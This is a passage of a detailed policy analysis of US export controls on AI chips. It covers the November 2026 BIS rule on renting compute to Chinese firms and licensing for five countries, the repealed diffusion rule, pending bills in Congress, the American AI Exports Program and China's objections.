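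This leaves some room for evasion. A customer could rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators without crossing the threshold at any of them. This would work poorly for training a large model, because training chips need fast links between them. It would work better for answering queries, which an operator can divide among separate sites. The definition may also catch companies that aren't trying to evade it, since large cloud companies routinely connect their data centers. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers, and identifies the threshold and the counting method as subjects for comment.

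There may be a larger gap within the United States. The license applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. None of these seems to happen when a Chinese company rents chips that have never left a data center in Virginia. BIS presents the rule throughout as a measure about data centers abroad.

#### Existing customers and exempt uses

Many data centers were already renting to Chinese companies when the rule came out. Those that provide more than the threshold must have a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, if they want to continue. Applying by then is not enough under the rule's wording. Operators without a license "face future export restrictions".

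That penalty makes sense given the legal technique. Chips that an operator installed in 2025 are already abroad, and BIS may have trouble showing that continuing an old service involves a new export. But an operator that wants next year's chips will need American permission, or at least goodwill, so a threat to future supplies could be enough. The rule also contains statements about whether earlier deployments for Chinese customers were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these significant but contestable. Operators who relied on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions have an obvious interest in contesting the statements.

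BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media app plays next. It considers them less of a threat to national security than advanced AI models. The exemption should let Chinese shopping and video companies keep renting chips abroad for a large part of their business. But compliance is hard to prove, because the same chip can rank videos and later help train a language model, and the chip's operator may not be able to tell which it is doing without access to the customer's software.

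BIS will review all other applications case by case. A Chinese company that wants to buy AI chips for its own data center in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial, but an operator that wants to rent the same chips to that company may get a license.

#### Comparison with the diffusion rule's limit on renting

The diffusion rule would also have restricted renting by customers from anywhere outside the allied group, but only for training closed models above 10²⁶ operations.

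The November 2026 rule restricts rentals by the number of chips, whatever they are used for, apart from the exemption for recommender systems. It starts at a much lower level, since 760 H100s would need more than two years at peak speed to perform 10²⁶ operations. It also covers running finished models, which BIS says can support cyber-espionage and weapons development just as training can. But it applies only to companies from arms-embargoed countries and Macau, so an Indian developer can now rent any number of American chips to train a model of any size.

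### Licenses for five countries

The second new control requires a license for every shipment of AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless an exclusion or exception applies. BIS says these five countries have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

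All five were middle-tier countries under the diffusion rule and had been able to import freely while the rule went unenforced. Singapore stands out because it belongs to Group A:6, one of BIS's groups of allies and partners. In 2023, membership in that group was enough to exempt a country from the license requirement.

The license requirement does not apply when the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, as long as the supplier files reports, which Stan says are due monthly. Under the diffusion rule, a US cloud company that wanted to install 60,000 H100s in Malaysia would have needed approval as a universal validated end user, with the notice period and the 7% limit that came with it. Now it can order any number of the chips without a license.

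A Malaysian company with the same plan needs a license, and so does a Japanese or French one, because the exclusion in the November 2026 rule covers only American companies. This is a second change from the diffusion rule, which let companies from all 18 allied countries apply for universal status on nearly the same terms as American ones. BIS presumably trusts American companies more because it can reach them more easily through US courts, but the exclusion also gives them a commercial advantage over every foreign competitor in five growing markets.

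The exclusion does not apply to the control on renting. If the American company's data center in Malaysia provides more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese developer, the chips need a license.

BIS also addressed governments. It says that Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and it lists what might follow:

- restrictions on imports from the country into the United States
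- new license requirements for AI chips
- a lower standing for the country in the US export control system
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign companies and individuals involved

The first of these is unusual in an export rule. A country that buys few AI chips might not mind losing access to them, but it could lose a lot of American sales of its other goods. BIS did not say how it would decide whether a government had tolerated evasion or merely failed to notice it.

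### Tighter checks at chip factories

A third part of the rule concerns Chinese and other designers who have chips made abroad. In January 2025, a day after publishing the diffusion rule, BIS issued a separate measure on "foundry due diligence". Foundries such as TSMC and companies that package and test finished chips must presume that an advanced logic chip is an AI chip under the strictest control, and can ship it without the corresponding license only if they overcome that presumption.

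One way to do so is to show that the designer is on BIS's approved list or counts as "authorized". In April, BIS (2026) extended the deadline for designers' approval applications to December 31, 2026. After that date, applicants may count as authorized for 180 days. If a designer has neither status, the factory or packager has to rely on other evidence about the chip.

The November 2026 rule removes some of these other routes for designers in countries that need a license for AI chips. The routes that remain depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS wants more oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries. Since Malaysia, Singapore and the other three now need licenses, the change could affect their chip designers as well as China's. Being on the list of five is therefore more serious for Singapore than a license requirement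 on imports alone would be.

### What BIS repealed and what it kept

The November 2026 rule removed the diffusion rule's worldwide license requirement, and with it the caps on what middle-tier countries could import. BIS also removed several license exceptions and the control on model weights. It did not replace the control on weights, although in January 2025 it had worried more about stolen weights than about chips. BIS now tries to limit what Chinese developers can train, but the 10²⁶ threshold no longer triggers a license requirement when an American developer sends a closed model's weights abroad.

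Two parts of the diffusion rule survived, according to Morrison Foerster:

- **The worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips.**
- **The license exception for manufacturing.**

Without the worldwide reach, much of the new rule would have little force. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, and a server maker might ship them straight to Malaysia. Before the diffusion rule, the foreign direct product rule for AI chips was aimed at countries to which exports already required a license, and Malaysia was not among them. By keeping the worldwide version, BIS applied its new license requirements to chips that never pass through the United States.

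The manufacturing exception matters more now that Malaysia and Thailand, which both have electronics factories, are on the list, but it is narrow. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), it excludes companies with a parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, and it rules out model training and any activity unrelated to developing, producing or storing the hardware. A factory in Penang could test the servers it assembles but could not use them to start a cloud business.

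BIS also restored the earlier license requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which the diffusion rule had absorbed into its worldwide requirement. This gave the licenses for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates a clear legal basis again. The exclusion for American buyers applies only to the five newly listed countries, so a US cloud company can now build in Malaysia without a license but needs one to build in Abu Dhabi.

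### Country by country

The table compares the rules for the most powerful data center chips. Except in the last column, the buyer is a local company with no foreign parent and no special approval from BIS. A subsidiary of a Chinese company needed a license in every country and every period, and the new control on renting to Chinese companies also applies in every country.

| Country | Under the diffusion rule | May 2025 to November 2026 | Since November 19, 2026 | A US company building there now |
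|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | No license | No license | No license | No license |
| Poland, India | License above about 1,700 H100s a year; country cap of about 50,000 | No license | No license | No license |
| UAE, Saudi Arabia | Same as Poland | License | License | License |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil | Same as Poland | No license | License | No license, but the supplier must report |
| China | License, presumption of denial | License; from January 2026, case-by-case review up to about the H200's level | License, with the same review policy | License |

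## The case for limiting where compute goes

The officials who wrote the diffusion rule wanted Washington to have a say over large AI data centers almost everywhere, including in friendly countries. Many members of Congress share their worry about China, but the main chip bills before Congress would not ration chips for India or Poland. Both groups draw on much the same argument:

1. The most capable AI models have military value.
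2. Of the things a developer needs to build them, compute is the easiest to control.
3. Chips sold to any country can end up in China, or serve Chinese customers over a network.
4. The United States and its allies can keep their lead in compute.
5. Countries that want chips will accept security standards to get them.

### How well each step holds up

The military claim has the most official backing. In the diffusion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security cited its 2022 finding that certain foreign militaries and intelligence services would use AI to plan and make decisions faster and more accurately. The bureau also expected them to use AI in autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, goes further, calling the competition with China an arms race and saying "the winner will determine the future of global military superiority",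 according to WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026).

AI has military uses, but the claim that the largest models will decide military superiority is a forecast. BIS had restricted even small numbers of chips because it thought they were enough to help a foreign military, and a program that classifies radar signals needs far less compute than a frontier model. The military argument therefore supports keeping chips out of China more directly than it supports limiting how many Brazil can buy. To justify worldwide limits, officials also had to assume that the most advanced models would be dangerous in many hands.

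The strongest part of the case is the mostly factual claim that compute is the easiest input to control. BIS pointed out that developers often publish a model's basic design and supporting code, or others can reverse-engineer them, whereas training a leading model takes a large cluster of advanced chips. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues had made the argument more fully in 2024. Unlike algorithms, advanced chips are made by only a few companies, and regulators can count them, keep them from particular buyers and detect the large data centers that use them.

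Even so, limiting access to compute only partly limits what developers can do. Better training methods let them reach the same level of capability with fewer chips, and anyone can download an open-weight model. The officials who wrote the rule accepted this. They hoped to delay the spread of each generation of models by about a year, and they exempted open-weight models altogether.

BIS saw some risk of leaks in any export, even to a vetted company in an allied country. Few dispute that leaks happen. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. Adversaries can also rent access to chips. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat,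 objecting to adversaries "simply renting what they can't buy".

It is less clear how much a worldwide license requirement would help. The requirement would give BIS a record of where chips are, who has them and what they are for. A cap would also limit how many chips a careless country could lose. But 50,000 H100s would still be a lot to lose, and a cap would not show which chips had gone missing.

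Much of the case depends on a prediction that the US lead will last. The Export Control Reform Act treats technological leadership as a national security interest in itself, so BIS did not have to show that each shipment would cause a specific harm. But withholding chips preserves the lead only if China cannot make enough of its own, which is why many supporters also want tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Some also argue that while factory capacity is short, each chip made for a Chinese buyer uses capacity that could have served an American one.

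The last step in the argument is that the US can use access to compute as a bargaining tool. BIS said it wanted the country caps to encourage companies to apply for validated status and accept its security conditions. This works only if buyers have no good alternative, so it depends on the US lead in compute.

The United States may be able to get such conditions accepted without caps. On November 30, 2026, with no caps in force, Nvidia said it would require customers outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which Faisal reports can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia was under government pressure, since Congress was close to passing a tracking requirement, but no country had to accept a quota.

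### Capping most of the world or denying China

Suppose an Indian company with good security and no Chinese customers wants to build a data center with 100,000 H100s. Someone whose only goal is to keep chips from China would allow the sale, perhaps with checks that the chips stay in India. Under the diffusion rule, the company would have needed validated status, and BIS would still have limited how quickly it could grow.

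The Biden administration had reasons to limit where compute went even when no Chinese buyer was involved. It wanted to gain time to study new models, guard against the theft of weights, and keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries.

One plausible argument for that last aim is that a host government controls a data center's land, power supply and legal environment, and a friendly government may be replaced by a hostile one while the data center is still in use. But because the concern is about what a country might do later, its good conduct now cannot fully resolve it. The argument would therefore justify limits on almost any country outside a small group, and people can reasonably disagree about how large that group should be.

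BIS argued that the rule would leave trade in AI models and chips "largely unimpeded" because it focused on the frontier. That seems fair for a university or mid-sized company ordering a few hundred chips, but it is much less convincing for an Indian cloud company that hopes to compete with Amazon or Microsoft.

Anthropic was a prominent supporter of the rule among AI developers. In April 2025 it asked the Commerce Department to lower the number of chips that middle-tier buyers could order without a license, because smugglers could exploit small orders. But it also wanted countries with secure data centers to have access to more chips through agreements between governments. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome because it competes with Chinese developers for customers and with other buyers for chips.

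Supporters of the narrower policy talk mainly about China. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, welcomed the November 2026 rule by saying that the most advanced American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". His statement, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), did not call for limits on anyone else's purchases. It leaves room for unlimited sales to partners without quite endorsing them.

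Denying chips to China has some public support. In a Ronald Reagan Institute survey published on December 3, 2026, 57% of respondents said the government should strictly limit sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and 36% disagreed. Banks claimed that more than 60% of Americans oppose sending China the highest-end chips. His figure seems to come from a different question, on which 64% put preventing a Chinese military advantage ahead of letting American firms sell abroad. As described in IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), neither question was about rationing chips to friendly countries.

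The two camps would disagree even if BIS could verify where every exported chip was and who was using it. Someone concerned only with China would then have little reason to limit sales to India. The officials who wrote the diffusion rule would still have a reason, because they also cared about where the largest models were trained and stored.

### The bills in Congress

None of the main bills would bring back country caps. They would mostly restrict what China can buy, rent or manufacture, though one would affect chips shipped anywhere abroad.

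| Bill | Main provisions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban on sending Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to countries of concern for at least 18 months; licenses and congressional review for weaker AI chips | In the House text of the annual defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad | In the same text |
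| MATCH Act | Limits on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment in China, with pressure on allies to do the same | In the same text, in softened form |
| Remote Access Security Act | Clear legal authority to control remote access to chips | Passed the House in January 2026; the defense bill has related language |
| Cloud Security Act | Voluntary reporting of suspected misuse by cloud companies | Introduced in the House in June 2026 |
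| GAIN AI Act | Priority for American buyers over buyers in countries of concern | Dropped from the previous year's defense bill |

The annual defense bill is a good vehicle for the chip measures because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. In July, WBIW reported that Senator Banks had got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version (*Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing denounced the plan to include three chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the measures needed from congressional leaders.

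A senior House Republican released the text of the defense bill on December 8. It runs to more than 4,000 pages, and the House could vote on it within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (US House of Representatives, 2026), also covers the State Department, the intelligence agencies, water projects and forests. A member who dislikes the chip measures could oppose them on the final vote only by voting against the whole bill.

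A measure included in a draft bill can still be dropped, as Banks's GAIN AI Act was. The act, which the Senate passed in 2025, would have given American companies access to advanced chips before anyone could export them to China or other adversaries. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing, and Congress left it out of the final defense bill. Banks says its core principles survived in BIS's January 2026 policy on chips up to about the level of the H200.

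#### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Banks introduced the act in April 2026 with two Republican and three Democratic cosponsors, including Elizabeth Warren, a prominent progressive. The act's "countries of concern" include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

Suppose Nvidia applies to sell 20,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company after the act becomes law. It would need a license for the sale because the act forbids blanket approvals. Before approving it, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce US supply, divert chip factories' capacity, break existing controls, or give unauthorized parties remote access. Congress would then have 30 days to block the license, according to Faisal. Nvidia could not get a license to sell the company B300s, which are Blackwell chips, for at least 18 months.

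The administration already bars Blackwell sales to China, so the ban would change little at first. It would mainly stop the administration from relaxing that policy the way BIS relaxed its policy on weaker chips in January 2026. The ban would also last only 18 months, which is short for those who expect the competition with China to last for decades.

The defense bill would also make Commerce require a license for remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, a former official on Biden's National Security Council whom Shepardson and Freifeld quote. The November 2026 rule already contains such a requirement, but a later administration could repeal a rule without Congress, which it could not do with a statute.

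#### Tracking, renting and equipment

The Chip Security Act is the closest of these bills to the diffusion rule in geographical reach. Its aim, in Warren's words, is that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". A buyer in Poland could have as many chips as it liked, but someone would have to keep track of them. In a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist also recommended location checks to fight smuggling. Tracking might catch a smuggler who moves chips to China, but it would not catch a data center that keeps its chips in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese developer, so controls on renting are also needed.

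The Remote Access Security Act would extend export control law to chips that a foreign customer uses over a network. Gottheimer and Moolenaar's Cloud Security Act is much milder. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. That could be useful for chips inside the United States, where the November 2026 rule appears to have a gap, but a company that valued a Chinese customer could choose not to report that customer.

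The MATCH Act is meant to keep China from making its own chips. It would restrict the sale and servicing of machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls with US ones. In negotiations, lawmakers replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement for US permission. McGuire said the act would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several critical machines that China can currently buy.

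### Would caps push partners toward China?

Critics of the diffusion rule say that caps insult friendly governments and give them a reason to buy from China. The caps did cause offense, as the European Commission's protest over the list of allies showed.

BIS partly addressed this objection in the rule. People in capped countries could keep using the best American models over the internet, and companies with good security could earn larger allowances. BIS expected the benefits to reach poorer countries too, for example through personal tutoring software and better climate models. But many governments want their own data centers, and online access to American models will do little to reassure officials who fear that Washington may one day cut it off.

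Supporters' stronger reply is that no rival had chips to offer in quantity. Heim, by then at the research organization RAND, made a similar argument when the rule came out, saying that China had few advanced chips to export and that its own companies needed them. If so, a capped country could not easily switch suppliers, and Washington would have a few years to set terms. The caps themselves ran only through 2027.

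The reply depends on how many chips China can make and spare, and it answers only part of the objection. A Malaysian operator at its limit could keep its Nvidia chips and add some from Huawei, so even modest Chinese exports could matter. A country could also adopt Chinese open-weight models and run them on American chips. And Washington needs customs officers in places such as Malaysia and Singapore to help stop smuggling, but their governments may be less willing to help if they resent the caps.

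Those who want only to restrict China avoid most of these problems, because they would leave ordinary sales to partners alone. Their difficulty is with the allies that make chipmaking equipment. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so supporters of the MATCH Act are asking the Dutch to give up significant sales for an American policy. They are again counting on a lack of alternatives, since ASML's machines depend on American technology.

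## The case for spreading American AI technology widely

The officials who wrote the diffusion rule saw exports of advanced chips to countries such as Indonesia as a risk to manage, but many people in the Trump administration and the chip industry see them as sales that Huawei did not get. David Sacks, the White House's "AI czar" in 2025, complained that the Biden administration had treated diffusion as "a dirty word" when it is how technology companies win, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Sacks still wanted to keep advanced chips from adversaries, but he also wanted export policy to take market share into account. CIO Dive reported him saying that if Huawei is everywhere in five years with 80% of the market, "that means we lost".

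His colleague Sriram Krishnan said much the same about the race with China, that "the metric is market share". He meant share of the whole AI stack, which includes chips, models and applications. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) points out that this share is hard to calculate. If an Indonesian bank runs Alibaba's free model on Nvidia's chips, the United States is ahead in chips and China in models.

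### Industry's objections to the diffusion rule

Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle all lobbied against the rule before it came out, and that Nvidia was earning more from chip sales abroad than at home. In December 2024, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and four other trade groups wrote to the Biden administration to object to the rule's reported contents and the rush to issue it (CCIA, 2025).

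Microsoft's main complaint, in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep in the AI global race*, was that customers in middle-tier countries could no longer be confident of getting more computing power when they needed it. The company had just announced a $700 million expansion of its data centers in Poland, whose leaders were wondering why Washington had put their country in the middle tier. The complaint is a good one, because a customer that moves its business onto a cloud service commits itself for years. A cap that might limit a customer in 2027 could therefore affect what it buys in 2025.

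The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, asked why BIS had drawn up a new list of trusted countries when it already had groups A:5 and A:6. It also expected the caps to distort the market, with buyers applying early and for more chips than they needed, to get in before the cap filled and to shut out competitors. It expected universal validated status to concentrate business in a few large cloud companies.

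Much of the association's submission is about paperwork. For example, the exception for manufacturers covered the production of AI hardware but not its repair. The association also feared that BIS would count the same processing power several times as unfinished chips moved between factories in different countries. In its hypothetical example, 0.9 million TPP of real capacity counted as 2.7 million TPP against the caps. The association doubted that BIS had enough staff to run the system.

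Oracle also objected to the security conditions. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025), an Oracle executive, attacked a draft of the rule and argued that most AI chips in commercial clouds do ordinary work such as detecting fraud. Few of the data centers involved met the US government security standard that approved operators would need. Glueck wanted BIS to concentrate on dangerous uses and on the very largest clusters, which use too much electricity to hide. This was a serious alternative because it would have left most buyers alone. But he also called worries about diversion unfounded, which is hard to defend now that Nvidia's own chief executive acknowledges that smugglers get its chips into China.

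Microsoft wanted to keep the rule's security standards and restrictions on use, and to drop only the quantity limits and the second-class status for partners. NVIDIA rejected the whole rule, saying it "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security". It also complained that the rule would control technology found in gaming computers. This was mostly wrong, since the rule largely exempted gaming chips.

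The Trump administration largely accepted the industry's view. A BIS spokesperson told MeriTalk that the rule was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and would hold back American innovation.

### How a sale is supposed to become a lasting lead

The wider argument is about what a sale today does to the competition with China years from now:

1. American companies sell widely while they lead, and gain market share.
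2. Developers write software for the most widely used chips, which become the standard.
3. Customers who depend on that software stay.
4. The revenue pays for the next generation of chips.

If Washington refuses to sell, buyers turn to China and the same process works in China's favor.

Sacks described the opportunity as temporary, saying in Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition* that the United States would regret failing to "saturate the global demand while we have this market to ourselves". However, saturating demand requires spare chips. When TSMC's factories are full, a chip Nvidia sells to Jakarta is one it cannot sell in Texas. Selling widely may well raise the American share in Indonesia in that case, but it changes only where American chips go, not how many there are.

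Nvidia's market share helps it attract and keep developers. Programmers usually write software for its chips with CUDA, the company's own programming platform. To move to Huawei's Ascend chips, they have to adapt and retest their code and give up many ready-made tools. Each additional CUDA user also makes it more worthwhile to write new tools for the platform, a network effect that Sacks mentioned in an interview with the radio host Hugh Hewitt.

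How much it ties a given buyer to American chips is an empirical question. A laboratory that writes its own training code has a lot to lose by switching, while a company that downloads a finished model, or sends queries to someone else's, may hardly notice which chips run the model. Using American chips also does not guarantee that a buyer will use American models.

The most important claim in the dispute over caps is that buyers refused American chips will turn to China, and industry supported it poorly. Microsoft called the rule "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector". The Semiconductor Industry Association cited news reports about Alibaba's cloud business expanding abroad and a new Huawei data center in Egypt. Those reports show that Chinese companies wanted foreign customers, but not that they had enough chips to replace American supplies. Glueck wrote that the draft would shrink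 the global market for US chip firms by 80% and hand it to the Chinese. He gave no calculation, and the figure is hard to believe because the rule left the markets of the United States and its closest allies largely open.

This claim is also hard to reconcile with the talk of having the market to ourselves. If China cannot yet supply the world, the rule's supporters were right that a refused buyer had nowhere else to go. In an earlier post, *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, Glueck (2024) described the American lead in cloud computing as "currently insurmountable" while warning that the rule could end it. Both ideas can hold if the danger comes later: a buyer who meets a cap in 2026 waits, or helps to pay for an alternative, and by 2030 Huawei can deliver. The argument then depends on a forecast of Chinese production. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to check, before imposing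 controls, whether comparable foreign products were available in sufficient quantity. That is the right test, but the association did not apply it in its own submission.

Capped countries could also have drifted away from the United States without buying any Chinese chips. As Harithas points out, the rule exempted open-weight models, which gave middle-tier countries a reason to favor them, and China was presenting itself as the patron of open development through DeepSeek and others. Over the years the caps covered, this drift seems a more realistic danger than a mass switch to Huawei's chips.

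Microsoft compares the situation to 5G mobile networks, where Chinese suppliers rose quickly a decade ago. The comparison explains the anxiety but is only partly apt, because the leading supplier of AI chips is American. In 5G, Huawei could supply competitive equipment in large quantities, and no American company made complete networks.

Another argument for exports is that they help fund American investment and research. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, more than half of it in the United States, and said that its ability to keep investing at this level depended partly on exports. The chip industry has long made a similar argument. In August 2020, the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Export Control Rule Changes* defended commercial sales to China as a source of money for American chip research. Designing a chip costs about the same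 whether a company sells a thousand or a million, so larger sales make research easier to finance. But Nvidia spent about $13 billion on research and development in its fiscal year ending January 2025 and made a profit of about $73 billion, so it could have lost many sales to middle-tier countries without cutting its research. The argument is stronger for AMD, whose research budget in 2024 was several times its profit.

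#### Selling older chips to China

Sacks said that restricting China made sense, and in October 2025 he told Bloomberg, "I consider myself to be a China hawk". But he also defended selling China chips such as the H200. He told Hewitt that the H200 was now a "lagging" chip, and that selling it would take market share from Huawei and deprive the company of money to expand production.

Exporting H200 chips to China weakens Huawei only if Huawei loses sales it could otherwise have made. If Chinese customers already buy every Ascend chip Huawei can produce, the exports add to China's computing power and take few sales from Huawei. Beijing can also protect Huawei's market by discouraging purchases of American chips.

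### The American AI exports program

In July 2025, the administration's AI Action Plan, a government-wide policy program, called for "full-stack AI export packages" for allies. That month President Trump signed Executive Order 14320 to set up a program for them, which is the administration's main instrument for spreading the technology. According to the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), the order is meant to get American technologies, standards and governance models adopted worldwide. It was unclear what a company would have to offer. Hyperdimensional's *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"*, a policy newsletter essay, describes much confusion about the word "stack", including inside the government.

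The Commerce Department's export promotion agency gave its answer in April 2026, in International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A group of companies, called a consortium, applies together with a package that covers five layers:

| Layer | What it includes | Main condition on suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, storage, networking, cloud services | The agency presumes that 51% US content is enough |
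| Data | Data pipelines and labeling | No control from a country of concern |
| Models | AI models and systems | Owner at least 51% American, with an alternative for open-weight models |
| Security | Protection of the models and systems | No control from a country of concern |
| Applications | Software for fields such as health care or finance | No control from a country of concern |

An American company without a foreign parent must lead each consortium. Foreign companies may join, but companies based in or controlled from a country of concern, such as China, may not take part, even as subcontractors or local partners. A French open-weight model qualifies if an American company deploys and supports it. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models do not qualify under any arrangement, so the Indonesian bank that runs Alibaba's model on Nvidia's chips could not get that combination through the program.

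The hardware condition could be hard to meet, because the agency counts value from manufacturing in the United States, while most AI chips and much of their memory come from Asia. But the 51% threshold is a presumption, and the agency can approve a package that falls short. In exceptional cases it can also let a foreign "national champion" supply the model or most of the hardware, though only for packages in its home country. A French developer could therefore supply the model in a package for France, but not in one for Morocco.

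Once a package is approved, American trade officials add it to the list they show to foreign governments and companies. The consortium may get introductions to officials, faster review of its export licenses and referrals for government financing, but the program doesn't guarantee a license or a loan. *Promoting the Stack*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation among the agencies that are supposed to help.

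IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that companies submitted 78 applications by the end of June, three times as many as officials had expected, and that officials worried about staff shortages. The department approved the first 33 consortia on November 16, 2026, four and a half months after applications closed. Nineteen companies lead them, some more than one. Selection gives companies access to support but no export contract, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). A second phase, for companies pursuing a particular deal, opened on November 30. These applicants need to offer only the layers the buyer wants, which is probably closer to how most customers buy.

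It is too early to know whether the program will win customers who would otherwise have chosen Chinese technology. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that it could become a way of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. For example, the business software company Salesforce, which leads one of the 33 consortia, already supports government work in more than 30 countries, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. The call for proposals partly addresses this problem by favoring markets where a buyer is choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern, and where American officials could influence the choice. But the department can approve a package for any market.

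### Pax Silica

The export program is aimed at customers, while Pax Silica, a coalition that the State Department launched in December 2025, is mainly about suppliers. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and Israel were among the first to sign its declaration. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed in January 2026 and India in February. Taiwan and the Netherlands, where TSMC and ASML are based, took part in the launch meeting but did not sign the declaration there.

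Members promise to cooperate on the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips, data centers and models. They also promise to reduce dependencies that another country could exploit and to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration is not legally binding and gives no member a right to American chips. Eleven months after Singapore signed it, BIS put Singapore on its list of five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

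The practical results so far are mostly new trade arrangements. In August 2026 the State Department launched a program to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). IANS reports that by July the administration had also signed more than 28 critical minerals agreements to make American companies less dependent on China. These agreements can take many years to produce a working mine or refinery, so their effect on chip production will be slow to appear.

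### Promotion and control on the same day

The administration has not followed its own argument consistently. The draft rule of early 2026 would have made the largest chip purchases depend on investment in US data centers. Sacks had named both building the most AI infrastructure and developing the biggest ecosystem as ways to win the race, and the condition would have served the first at the expense of the second. A foreign government that has to pay for a data center in the United States before it can build one at home has another reason to look for a different supplier. Three days after Commerce withdrew the draft, its under secretary for trade, William Kimmitt, said that American leadership in AI "depends on our ability to export", according to the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026).

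Something similar happened on November 16, when Commerce announced the 33 consortia and BIS released its rule requiring licenses for chip sales to Malaysia and four other markets. BIS says the licenses address the risk of diversion, and Sacks had always said that security had to be balanced against market share. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, puts the timing in a more political context, describing the rule as the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

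Industry's old objection about confidence also applies to the new licenses. A Malaysian operator that could order freely in October now needs a license from BIS, and cannot be sure it would get one in two years. However, the new rule sets no cap, and an approved consortium may get faster review. Governments that negotiate their own deals can get generous access. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) promises exports worth tens of billions of dollars.

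The combination is more coherent than it looks because American buyers are exempt from the new licenses. American technology may spread widely, but more of it will remain American-owned. That is a good result by Krishnan's measure, market share, but it is less attractive to a government that wants to own its computing power.

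## China's case for self-reliance and open cooperation

Chinese officials have responded to both American approaches in much the same terms. In January 2025 the Foreign Ministry accused the Biden administration of overstretching national security and abusing export controls, and in November 2026 it accused the Trump administration of the same things. These accusations are part of a broader argument that nobody can rely on American supplies, because Washington controls a chokepoint in the chip supply chain and uses it for commercial and political gain. On this view, China must make its own chips, and its open-weight models and cheaper systems let other countries develop AI without American permission.

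### Objections to the American rules

The Commerce Ministry complained in January 2025 that the diffusion rule obstructed third parties' normal trade with China, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025). That was true of one condition, which required approved data center operators to stop depending on Chinese AI chips. It describes the caps poorly, because a buyer in a capped country such as Indonesia would mainly have lost trade with the United States. The Foreign Ministry appealed to poorer countries instead. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said AI should not become "a game for the rich countries and the wealthy", according to Global Times' *AI is humanity's common asset* (2025).

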